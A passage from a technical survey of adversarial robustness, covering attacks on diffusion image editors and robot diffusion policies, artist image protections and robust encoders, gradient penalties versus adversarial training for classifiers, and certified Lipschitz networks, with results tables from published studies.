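By other measures, the attack did some damage to the pixel-space models. At the largest limit, the structural similarity between the edit and the original photograph fell from 0.84 to 0.76 for stage II of DeepFloyd IF, but from 0.68 to 0.34 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Two stronger attacks, one computed through the whole editing process, also failed on pixel-space models.

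Xue and Chen attribute this robustness to training, in which a denoiser learns to remove Gaussian noise of many sizes. The Gaussian example fits that explanation, because sampling removes most of a perturbation that looks like static. In a latent model, however, the encoder may turn the static into a change of content before the denoiser acts.

These were ordinary pixel-space models. An added smoothness penalty would have had at most 2 points of FID to recover in this test, so it could hardly have justified its cost in image quality. (The attack by Briglia and colleagues did severe damage to a pixel-space model, but it interfered hundreds of times during sampling, with much larger perturbations.)

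The pixel-space results also have limits. Stage II of DeepFloyd IF takes a low-resolution version of the picture as a second input, which Xue and Chen did not perturb. The denoiser also shows signs of internal weakness. Yang, Cao and colleagues measured how much a perturbation changed the output of each block in a pixel-space network. The changes were small in the early blocks, grew large in the middle of the later ones and mostly disappeared by the final output. They suspect that connections from earlier layers, which the perturbation had barely affected, corrected the output.

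Shih, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Is Not a Barrier*, exploited this kind of weakness. Their attack disturbs the denoiser's internal features instead of maximising its final error, and it disrupted edits by the main pixel-space models. It uses a separate autoencoder to shape the perturbation so that the altered image still looks natural. They accept that these models resist changes to single pixels, but find them vulnerable to changes to visual features. Removing a diffusion model's encoder therefore blocks the easiest attack but does not make the model safe against attackers who adapt.

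### Attacks through the conditioning input

The clearest measurements of attacks through a conditioning input come from robotics. A diffusion policy is a diffusion model that generates a short sequence of robot movements by denoising a random sequence, conditioned on a camera image. The usual penalty smooths the network's response to the noisy state, which here is the sequence of movements, but not its response to the image.

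Suppose that the right movement $a$ depends on a single number $c$, which an image encoder reads from the camera. Given $c$, let the movements in the training data be Gaussian with mean $kc$ and variance $v$. The true score is

$$s(a,\sigma,c)=-\frac{a-kc}{v+\sigma^2} .$$

Adding a penalty of weight $g$ on the squared slope in $a$ changes the best score to

$$s(a,\sigma,c)=-\frac{a-kc}{v+g+\sigma^2} .$$

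The penalty makes the sampler's pull on the movement gentler, but the pull is still towards $kc$. If an attacker changes $c$ by 0.1 and $k$ is 5, the finished movement shifts by almost exactly 0.5 with or without the penalty. The false condition is present at every step, whereas a nudge to the noisy movement would fade during the later steps.

In *Diffusion Policy Attacker*, Chen, Xue and Chen (2024) attacked pretrained policies on six simulated tasks, changing each pixel of the camera image by at most 3% of its range. The table covers transformer policies trained on demonstrations by skilled operators. Each figure is a success rate over 50 attempts, except for Push-T, where it is an average score. Both attacks are meant to force a particular wrong movement.

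| Task | Clean image | Random noise | One fixed perturbation | New perturbation for each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Can | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Lift | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Square | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |
| Transport | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool hang | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |

The policies tolerate random noise far better than adversarial perturbations, so their movements must be highly sensitive to image changes in a few directions. Stronger random noise also makes them fail. In *VLM-TDP* (2025), a diffusion policy's success rate fell to 0% when the noise in the camera images had a standard deviation of 0.32.

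Chen and colleagues also compared the image encoder's output before and after perturbing 1,000 images. Successful attacks changed the output far more than random noise or failed attacks did, and they conclude that the encoder is the part under attack. The encoder therefore passes a large disturbance to the denoiser, but the measurement does not show how the denoiser would react to a small one, because nobody perturbed the encoder's output directly.

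On the Lift task, an attack that searched through all the denoising steps took over a minute per image and left a task success rate of 0.52, while one that searched through single steps took 1.3 seconds and left 0.02. This reverses the usual pattern in image editing, where attacks get stronger when the search covers more of the diffusion process. Chen and colleagues suspect that the sampler's randomness spoils the longer search.

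An attacker doesn't need access to the camera feed either. In another simulation, a printed patch covering about 5% of the view cut one policy's success rate on the Can task from 0.98 to 0.16, while a random patch cut it to 0.90.

Patil, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *How vulnerable is my policy?*, compared diffusion policies with four other ways of learning from demonstrations. They call diffusion policies the most robust of the five, but their PGD results are less clear:

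| Method | Lift, clean | Lift, PGD | Push-T, clean | Push-T, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| Direct prediction of the movement | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| Recurrent network with a mixture of Gaussians | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Energy-based model | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Transformer with discrete movement codes | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.10 |

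The diffusion policy comes second on both tasks. It does best against perturbations designed for another method. On Push-T, it scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against these, compared with 0.82 under random noise. A fixed perturbation designed for the diffusion policy itself cut its score to 0.14.

Patil and colleagues attribute some of the robustness to how the policy plans: it carries out several movements before using a new camera image, so it uses perturbed images less often. When they made it use new images more often, it became easier to attack. This part of the robustness comes from the control loop, so it is not evidence that the denoiser is smooth.

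Later attacks are more practical. *DRIFT* (2026) reliably makes a flow-matching robot policy fail with a patch that covers about 2% of the wrist camera's image. In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (2026), an attacker steers a diffusion policy towards chosen behaviour while it runs. Both attacks leave the policy's weights unchanged, but the attacker has to know them to design the patch.

Developers can also smooth the conditioning path, but the evidence is mixed. Patil and colleagues tried randomized smoothing, which averages the policy's output over many noisy copies of the camera image. Under PGD attack, it raised the diffusion policy's success on Lift from 0.25 to 0.98, but raised its score on Push-T only from 0.23 to 0.24. Push-T often allows more than one good movement, and they think averaging produces a movement between the good ones. A penalty on the network's response to the image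 could cause a similar problem wherever a small difference in the scene should lead to a completely different movement.

*RobustVLA* (2025) trains a flow-matching policy against worst-case disturbances. As the policy's worst-case training loss fell by about two thirds, from 0.0686 to 0.0240, its success rate under perturbed movements rose only from 44.5% to 53.3%. This comparison did not include perturbed images.

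Changing the policy's conditioning input may help more. *Object-Centric Conditioning for Visuomotor Flow Matching* (2026) gives the policy a description of the relevant objects instead of features of the whole image. The success rates of standard diffusion and flow-matching policies dropped to almost zero with new backgrounds, lighting and starting positions, while the object-based policy did much better. Those changes were not adversarial, and an attacker could still try to fool the part that identifies the objects.

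### Artists depend on the weak encoder

People who do not want a model to copy their work can exploit the encoder's weakness. Glaze, a tool for artists, slightly alters a picture so that a model fine-tuned on it fails to learn the artist's style. Like the encoder attack by Salman and colleagues, it distorts the code. Newer methods still target the encoder. *VOID* (2026) increases the uncertainty that the encoder attaches to a code, so the diffusion model starts from a badly blurred description of the picture.

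A smoothness penalty on the score network alone would probably leave most of this protection intact, since the distortion happens before the denoiser acts. Smoothing the encoder removes much of it. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) retrains Stable Diffusion's encoder with adversarial training and leaves the decoder unchanged. Each training step uses PGD to search for a change of at most 8/255 per pixel that spoils the reconstruction, then updates the encoder to make the reconstruction match the clean image despite that change. A second loss term keeps the codes of clean images close to their old values so that the existing denoiser can still use them.

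They then edited 100 protected images and measured the FID between those edits and edits of the unprotected originals. The new encoder lowered this FID from 221.1 to 68.42 for Salman and colleagues' protection, from 146.1 to 60.50 for Mist, and from 86.40 to 57.32 for Glaze. Quality on clean images hardly changed. The FID of reconstructed photographs improved from 8.79 to 7.92, while a perceptual measure of error worsened slightly.

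This is the best evidence that developers can extend smoothness training beyond the denoiser. The training took only 5,000 steps, although each included a ten-step search. As usual, there was a trade-off between robustness and the quality of clean reconstructions. Giving less weight to the term that preserves the old codes made the encoder more robust, but removing the term raised the FID for clean reconstructions to 15.46.

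However, Lee and colleagues used the same protected images with both encoders, so the perturbations were probably not tailored to the new one. An artist who could tailor perturbations to the new encoder might find some that still work. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) suggests a way to measure how much this tailoring matters. It trains a replacement encoder to map images with Gaussian noise to the codes that the original encoder gives the clean images. If a protection fails against the replacement, it depended on peculiarities of the original encoder.

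A robust encoder can help developers but harm artists. A developer may want one to stop data poisoning such as Nightshade, and the encoder by Lee and colleagues kept Nightshade's success rate low even when the perturbations were visibly large. But the encoder counters perturbations whether they are meant to sabotage a model or to refuse consent, so a stranger can also use it to edit a protected portrait or imitate a protected painting. Lee and colleagues call Nightshade a malicious attack and Glaze a protection, although the same researcher was lead author of both.

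People who want to copy protected work can also train a model to resist the protection. Peng and colleagues add small trainable adapters to the autoencoder so that it reconstructs protected pictures correctly, which weakens every kind of protection they tested. They present the method as a way to test how robust protections are.

Pixel-space models create the same conflict, because they can clean an image before a latent model edits it. Xue and Chen tested this on pictures protected with AdvDM, a method that attacks the whole latent model. Edits of the unprotected pictures had an FID of 166, and protection raised it to 297. Cleaning the protected pictures with DeepFloyd IF, a pixel-space model, before editing lowered the FID to 161, while cleaning them with a latent model gave 300.

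Yang, Cao and colleagues designed perturbations to survive this kind of cleaning. The perturbations target fine detail, which the pixel-space model controls less tightly, and the model's ability to respond differently at different noise levels. They make the final imitations more visibly distorted, but the researchers consider it infeasible to disrupt the picture's overall structure the way attacks through a latent model's encoder can.

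## How well do gradient and Jacobian penalties protect image classifiers?

Researchers have penalised neural networks' sensitivity to their inputs for more than thirty years, and since 2020 they have had a standard set of strong attacks for testing how well this protects image classifiers. The best gradient penalties now protect almost as well as adversarial training against small perturbations, but the gap widens as the perturbations grow.

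### From better generalisation to defence

Drucker and LeCun proposed double backpropagation in 1992 to help networks generalise to new data. Backpropagation can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input as well as the weights. The input gradient measures how strongly each pixel value affects the loss. Double backpropagation adds the size of this gradient to the loss, then runs a second backward pass to find the weight changes that would shrink the gradient. *DREG* (2026), a recent descendant, penalises the Jacobian layer by layer.

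The idea became a defence after Szegedy and colleagues discovered adversarial examples in 2013. Ross and Doshi-Velez penalised the length of the loss gradient in 2017. Jakubovitz and Giryes penalised the Frobenius norm of the classifier's whole Jacobian in 2018, and a year later Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida estimated that norm from a few random projections.

Penalising the loss gradient is not the same as penalising the Jacobian. A classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class, and its input gradient is

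$$\nabla_x \ell = J^\top (p - y) ,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the logits, $p$ lists the predicted probabilities, and $y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 99.9%, no entry of $p-y$ is larger than 0.001. The loss gradient can then be tiny although the logits are steep, and PGD has little to follow. This is one way in which gradient masking arises.

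Figures in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) fit this explanation. A ten-step PGD attack on an ordinary ImageNet classifier failed on only 0.25% of images. The size of the loss gradient averaged 0.030 on those images and 3,021 on the others. AutoAttack, the standard combination of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients, reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero.

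Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues cite seven earlier studies of gradient penalties, whose results they call either inconclusive or poor on large datasets such as ImageNet.

### Why a gradient penalty resembles adversarial training

Adversarial training minimises the loss at the worst perturbed input, $\max_\delta \ell(x+\delta)$. For a small perturbation the loss is close to a straight line:

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \delta^\top \nabla_x \ell(x) .$$

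Suppose the attacker may change each pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$. The largest increase comes from moving every value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, so $\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\ell)$. The increase is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute entries of the gradient, which is its $L_1$ norm. To first order, adversarial training therefore minimises

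$$\ell(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|_1 .$$

If the attacker's limit applies to the length of the whole perturbation instead, the Euclidean length of the gradient replaces the $L_1$ norm. For example, take an image with two pixels, a gradient of $(3,-4)$ and a limit of 0.1. If the limit applies to each pixel, the worst change is $(0.1,-0.1)$, which raises the loss by 0.7. If it applies to the length, the worst change is $(0.06,-0.08)$, which raises the loss by 0.5.

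Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, give this derivation for a family of norms. They note that the perturbation for the per-pixel limit is exactly the one used by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack. A gradient penalty and one-step adversarial training are therefore the same method as long as the straight-line approximation holds. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2020) proved a similar connection between adversarial training and penalties on the Jacobian. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) uses their theorem to justify a new Jacobian penalty, which improved clean and robust accuracy on two datasets of small photographs. However, the tests used FGSM and PGD, which are weaker attacks than AutoAttack.

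Experiments on MNIST support the approximation for small perturbations. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) tests a penalty that needs no input derivatives. The penalty matched adversarial training with 40 search steps for perturbations of relative length up to 0.02, but protected less well against larger ones.

### Where the approximation fails

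The straight-line approximation leaves out curvature. The next term in the expansion is

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta ,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Take a loss with slope 1 and second derivative 100 along one direction. For a change of 0.001, curvature adds only 5% to the increase in the loss. For a change of 0.02 it doubles the increase, and for a change of 0.1 it contributes five times as much as the slope. A penalty on the slope at the training image could flatten the loss there and leave the curvature in place.

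One-step adversarial training fails abruptly when the loss surface becomes too curved. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) tests this method on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack. Training and testing with perturbations of up to 2/255 per pixel gave a robust accuracy of 74.72%, and 4/255 gave 61.58%. At 8/255, robust accuracy was 0.00%, although the network still classified 84.89% of clean images correctly. The training loss covers only the end point of a single step, so it can become low at that point while remaining high at others nearby. Starting the step from a random point raised robust accuracy at 8/255 to 35.77%.

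In 2019, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues directly penalised the curvature of the loss, and Qin and colleagues penalised its departure from a straight line. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, had scored both defences by late 2020. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 8/255.

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
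| Ordinary | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Curvature penalty | ResNet-18 | 83.11% | 38.50% |
| One-step adversarial training, random start | ResNet-18 | 83.34% | 43.21% |
| Local-linearity penalty | WideResNet-40-8 | 86.28% | 52.81% |
| PGD adversarial training, 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry without extra training data | WideResNet-70-16 | 85.29% | 57.14% |

The fairest comparison is between the two ResNet-18 models, where the curvature penalty scores almost 5 points lower than a simple form of adversarial training. The local-linearity penalty did much better than the 2018 version of adversarial training, but on a different network, and by 2020 several adversarially trained models had outperformed it.

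### A gradient penalty that works on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues return to the plain gradient penalty with a modern network, a Swin Transformer. They minimise the $L_1$ version of the loss derived above, with weights of 0.8 on the ordinary loss and 1.2 on the penalty, and never train on perturbed images. The table compares their method with three-step PGD adversarial training, using AutoAttack at three perturbation limits.

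| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The penalty trails adversarial training by 0.4, 1.2 and 4.5 points. The gap roughly triples or quadruples each time the perturbation limit doubles, as one would expect if the penalty misses a term that grows with the square of the perturbation. The adversarial model was trained for 4/255, so one trained for a smaller limit might lead by more at that limit. Increasing the penalty weight to 1.4 raised robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% and lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. A training step with the penalty took 2.5 times as long as an ordinary one, compared with 3.9 times for adversarial training.

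The choice of activation function, the simple nonlinear function that a network applies between its layers, explains much of the difference from earlier results. Older networks mostly use ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1. GELU and SiLU are rounded versions without the jump. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues swapped the activations in a ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, briefly retrained it, and then applied each defence. They tested at 4/255:

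| Defence | Activation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% |
| Gradient penalty | GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% |
| Adversarial training | ReLU | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| Adversarial training | GELU | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| Adversarial training | SiLU | 60.58% | 33.40% |

To reduce the penalty, training has to compute how the input gradient changes with the weights. With ReLU, part of that change happens in jumps, which derivatives do not capture. Adversarial training only needs the loss at a perturbed image, so it works with both ReLU and smooth activations. The penalty also needed an adaptive optimiser and a very low initial learning rate, and some earlier studies may have had worse results because they lacked these. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*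 (2026) examines the related question of how sharply an activation function should bend.

The robustness does not look like gradient masking. The penalty flattens only the cross-entropy gradient, so it is important to test attacks that use another loss or no gradients, and AutoAttack includes both. Doubling the number of iterations in most of its attacks raised their success rate by 0.02 percentage points. Perturbations designed for the adversarially trained model also did less damage to the penalised model than perturbations designed for the penalised model itself. One would expect the reverse if the gradients were masked.

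The evidence from CIFAR-10 is weaker. At 8/255, the penalty gave higher clean accuracy than adversarial training (77.74% against 69.81%) but lower robust accuracy (39.60% against 42.05%). This comparison favours the penalty because the adversarially trained model was a poor one. The one-step ResNet-18 model on the 2020 leaderboard beats the penalised model on both measures.

The remaining gap on ImageNet seems to come from how the models behave away from the training images. At clean images, the penalised and the adversarially trained Swin Transformers both have a loss gradient with an average length of 0.31, and their curvature is nearly the same. Along the path from a clean image to an attacked one, the curvature of the penalised model rises sharply, and its gradient and loss soon exceed those of the adversarially trained model. Measuring the penalty at images with Gaussian noise instead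 of at clean ones raised robust accuracy only from 51.66% to 52.04%.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried to control the gradient's direction without limiting its size. They noticed that robust classifiers respond mainly to edges in an image, whereas ordinary classifiers respond more to flat areas. A classifier trained to align its gradients with the edges reached a robust accuracy of 35.02% at 4/255, so robustness depends on where in the image a classifier is sensitive as well as on how sensitive it is.

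### Using a diffusion model to choose the directions

Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASER*, use the score to decide in which directions a classifier should be smooth. Let $f$ be a single number that summarises the classifier's decision, such as the margin between the correct class and its rivals, and let $s$ be the score. At each training image the program computes

$$r(x) = \Delta f(x) + s(x)^\top \nabla f(x) ,$$

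where the Laplacian $\Delta f$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $f$. It then penalises the variance of $r$ across the batch. The second term measures how much $f$ changes when the image moves along the score, towards more probable images. A cheaper version of the method, TASERLight, uses that term alone.

Gaussian data show how the penalty picks out directions. If the data have variance $v_i$ in direction $i$, the score in that direction is $-x_i/v_i$. For a linear $f$ with slopes $b_i$, the Laplacian is zero and the penalty is

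$$\sum_i \frac{b_i^2}{v_i} .$$

The penalty is therefore 100 times as large for a slope in a direction where the data have variance 0.01 as for the same slope in a direction where they have variance 1. An ordinary gradient penalty would be equal for both.

Kozyra and Reinert confirmed the effect on synthetic data near a sphere in an 80-dimensional space. TASERLight cut a network's average sensitivity to movements off the sphere from 0.827 to 0.055 and left its sensitivity along the sphere almost unchanged, at 6.217 compared with 6.117.

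In the attack tests, TASER was added to ordinary training and to five kinds of adversarial training, using the score from a DDPM that others had trained on CIFAR-10. TRADES adds a worst-case consistency penalty to the ordinary loss, MART concentrates on misclassified images, and AWP also perturbs the network's weights during training. The classifier was a ResNet-18, and each pixel could change by up to 8/255. The SPSA attack estimates gradients from the classifier's outputs. Each table cell gives accuracy without TASER and then with it.

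| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.88% → 70.92% | 0.00% → 10.60% | 6.00% → 27.90% |
| PGD | 66.03% → 65.64% | 17.80% → 26.20% | 30.70% → 40.50% |
| TRADES | 67.07% → 65.61% | 18.90% → 27.70% | 35.80% → 40.20% |
| TRADES with AWP | 67.90% → 68.87% | 27.30% → 29.90% | 40.80% → 42.50% |
| MART | 64.07% → 63.31% | 18.40% → 28.30% | 34.30% → 41.70% |
| MART with AWP | 66.96% → 66.14% | 25.70% → 31.20% | 38.90% → 43.60% |

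Kozyra and Reinert's headline figure is an average gain of 6.32 points over the five kinds of adversarial training. They measure each model's robustness as the mean of its accuracies under AutoAttack and SPSA, and warn against reading such a mean as the accuracy against an attacker who can choose the better attack for each image. For example, the ordinary classifier with TASER has a mean of 19.25%, but AutoAttack alone reduces its accuracy to 10.60%.

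Another limitation is that these classifiers trained without data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly flipping and cropping the training images. Kozyra and Reinert repeated the TRADES experiment with augmentation:

| Augmentation | Clean, without → with TASER | AutoAttack, without → with TASER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% → 65.9% | 22.0% → 29.4% |
| Flips | 72.3% → 65.4% | 28.7% → 30.0% |
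| Flips and crops | 74.1% → 61.9% | 34.4% → 25.7% |

TRADES with full augmentation and no TASER is more robust than any classifier trained with TASER in either table. In these tests, TASER recovered only part of the robustness that flips and crops provide with almost no extra computation. Kozyra and Reinert suspect that the diffusion model's score is wrong for augmented images. That is plausible for crops, which add artificial borders, but less so for flips, because a mirrored photograph is about as probable as the original. They acknowledge that their experiment does not isolate the cause.

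The attack tests also did not include an ordinary Jacobian penalty for comparison, so it is unclear how much the score's direction contributes to resisting attacks. A test with corrupted digits, such as blurred or noisy ones, gives a rough idea. Accuracy was 78.84% with no penalty, 84.05% with a Jacobian penalty and 86.43% with TASER. When Kozyra and Reinert rotated every score vector by 90 degrees, so that it pointed in a useless direction, TASER still reached 82.55%. About half of its improvement over no penalty in this test therefore did not depend on using the right direction.

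### The best current defences

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) audited the 186 robust models on RobustBench in July 2026. MeanSparse, a method that makes an adversarially trained network's internal features sparser after training, leads all four rankings. The table compares the leading models with the best ordinary classifiers.

| Dataset | Perturbation limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary classifier, clean |
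|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | total length 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per pixel | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

The leading score on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has risen by less than 10 points since November 2020, when it was 65.87%. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and stronger ones may exist elsewhere. When an attacker can change each pixel by up to 3% of its range, the leading CIFAR-10 model misclassifies about a quarter of images, including those it gets wrong without an attack.

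Classifiers trained with gradient penalties score well below these models. The best ImageNet result from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues is about 10 points lower, although part of that gap comes from their smaller network. On CIFAR-10, the gap is 36 points.

### What carries over to score networks

The problem with ReLU probably does not affect diffusion models much, because their networks commonly use smooth activations. Kozyra and Reinert's score networks, for example, use SiLU. Training should therefore be able to reduce a Jacobian penalty on a score network as reliably as it did for Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues on a Swin Transformer.

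The weakness between training points also applies to score networks, and may be more serious there because the slope of a score can change sign over a short distance. In the example with data at +1 and −1, a noisy sample at 0.5 with a noise level of 0.5 has a slope of −2.9, which shrinks disturbances. Briglia and colleagues limit their attack on the sampling steps to a shift of one noise standard deviation, which is enough to move this sample to the midpoint, where the slope is +12. A penalty based on the derivative at 0.5 would miss that steep region.

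A classifier and a score network differ most in how many input changes should leave their output unchanged. A CIFAR-10 classifier maps 3,072 inputs to 10 logits, so at any image there are at least 3,062 independent directions in which a tiny change has no first-order effect on the logits. Most changes to a photograph do not alter what it shows, so a classifier performs no worse if its output stays the same under them. However, *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* shows that forcing even a classifier's Jacobian to zero harms its performance. Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*, note that a classifier can also be vulnerable because it is insensitive to changes that do matter.

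A classifier's output should not change along directions in which clean images do not vary, but the score must change fastest along those directions. The success of gradient penalties on classifiers is therefore not evidence that the score should be flat.

The denoiser is a closer match to a classifier, because it should also ignore changes that lead away from the data. But it has to reproduce the variation among real images, which a classifier can mostly discard. *Noise & pattern* (2025), which trains a network to reveal defects by reconstructing images, argues that pulling the Jacobian towards zero suits classification but conflicts with faithful reconstruction. It pulls the Jacobian towards the identity matrix instead. Doing this in a denoiser would leave noise in the image.

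TASER depends on a steep score. If a smoothness penalty added 0.01 to the variances the diffusion model learned, the 100-fold difference in the Gaussian example would fall to about 25-fold, and the classifier would get much weaker guidance about which changes to ignore.

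## What do strict Lipschitz limits guarantee, and what do they cost in accuracy?

A smoothness penalty flattens a network at the points where training applies the penalty. Designers can instead build a network whose Lipschitz constant cannot exceed a known value, whatever weights it learns. For a classifier, such a limit gives certified robustness, a proof that no perturbation below a stated size can change the predicted class. The best certified classifiers are still much less accurate than ordinary ones on clean images, and researchers disagree about how much of that loss is unavoidable.

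### Building the limit into the network

The Lipschitz constant of a composition of functions is at most the product of their constants, so a network has a constant of at most 1 if each of its layers does. Common activation functions such as ReLU meet this condition, and the constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix.

Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. For example, $\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$ becomes $\mathrm{diag}(1,\tfrac13)$. The layer can no longer stretch any input, but it shrinks the second input to a third of its size. Ten such layers would shrink it about 59,000-fold, so the network's output would hardly depend on it.

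Orthogonal layers avoid this problem. Their weight matrices satisfy $W^\top W=I$, so they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. They also make the bound obtained by multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants more accurate. For the layers $\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(1,3)$, that bound is 9, but together they stretch vectors only threefold. For a stack of orthogonal matrices, the bound and the true constant are both 1.

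*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to train such layers. A penalty on $\|W^\top W-I\|_F^2$ pushes the weights towards orthogonality but does not guarantee it. A stricter method trains an unconstrained matrix $\theta$ and sets the layer's weight matrix to $W=\exp(\theta-\theta^\top)$, which is orthogonal for every $\theta$. With two inputs, this exponential is a rotation, and training adjusts its angle. Alternatively, the optimiser can start from an orthogonal matrix and multiply it by a small rotation at each step.

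*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses these small rotations to train classifiers with up to two billion parameters. It approximates each rotation with a few matrix multiplications and restores exact orthogonality once per epoch. The network combines information from neighbouring parts of an image by shifting some features one position, which also preserves length. *Orthogonium* (2025), a software library, reports that orthogonal layers cause a slowdown of only about 10% on ImageNet-scale tasks.

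Attention layers, which many recent image generators use, are harder to limit. They compute a weighted average of their inputs, and the weights also depend on the inputs, so their slope has no upper bound. Researchers have designed attention layers with a finite Lipschitz constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### From the gap between logits to a certified radius

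Let $F(x)$ be the list of logits, with Lipschitz constant $L$, and let $c$ be the predicted class. The gap between the two largest logits is

$$M(x)=F_c(x)-\max_{j\ne c}F_j(x) .$$

The difference $F_c-F_j$ is the inner product of $F$ with a vector that has one entry of 1, one of −1 and zeros elsewhere. This vector has length $\sqrt2$, so a perturbation $\delta$ changes the difference by at most $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|$. No other class can overtake $c$ while this is less than $M(x)$, so the certified radius is

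$$r(x)=\frac{M(x)}{\sqrt2\,L} .$$

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a version for other ways of measuring the perturbation.

Suppose a network with $L=1$ gives a CIFAR-10 image logits of 1.2, 0.7 and 0.1 for its three leading classes. The gap between the top two is 0.5, so the certified radius is 0.354. An attacker could change all 3,072 values by about 1.6 of the 256 brightness levels, or a single value by 90 levels, without changing the prediction. Multiplying every logit by ten would not increase the radius, because it would also multiply $L$ by ten.

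The calculation needs only one pass through the network. It proves that the prediction is stable, but the prediction can still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the prediction is both correct and certified at a given radius.

A software mistake can invalidate the proof. Brau and colleagues describe flaws that Tobler and colleagues found in the reference code for GloRo, a certified classifier. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found many adversarial examples within that distance.

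Power iteration also introduces error because it approaches the spectral norm from below. In the earlier example, where the norm is 3, using the starting estimate of 2.24 would overstate the radius by 34%. An underestimate only weakens a penalty, but a proof needs an upper bound on the norm.

### What the best certified networks achieve

Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with BRONet, a leading Lipschitz network from 2025. On CIFAR-10, the percentages of correct and certified images are:

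| Network | Generated training images | Clean | Length 0.14 | Length 0.28 | Length 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

The leading adversarially trained model on RobustBench keeps 87.28% accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of length up to 0.5. LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only 55.8%, at the slightly smaller length of 0.42. These figures measure different things, because a stronger attack could lower the RobustBench result but no attack within the certified length can push LipNeXt below 55.8%. LipNeXt's actual accuracy under attack may be higher, since the network can also resist attacks on some images it cannot certify.

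These certificates cover very little of the usual per-pixel attack. If an attacker changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the perturbation has a length of 1.74. A radius of 0.14 covers a change of only about 0.65/255 to every value.

Certified accuracy is much lower on ImageNet:

| Network | Target length | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, with generated images | 0.14 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
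| LipNeXt | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Adversarial training does far better in attack tests. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reports a vision transformer with 83.9% clean accuracy. Its accuracy is 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255 per pixel, compared with 62.12% for the RobustBench leader. Against perturbations of length 2, a kind of attack not used in its training, its accuracy is 70.4%, three times LipNeXt's certified accuracy at length 1. However, Wang's model was trained on more than a billion web images, about a thousand times as many as ImageNet contains, so the comparison does not isolate how much accuracy is lost to certification.

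### Must robustness cost accuracy?

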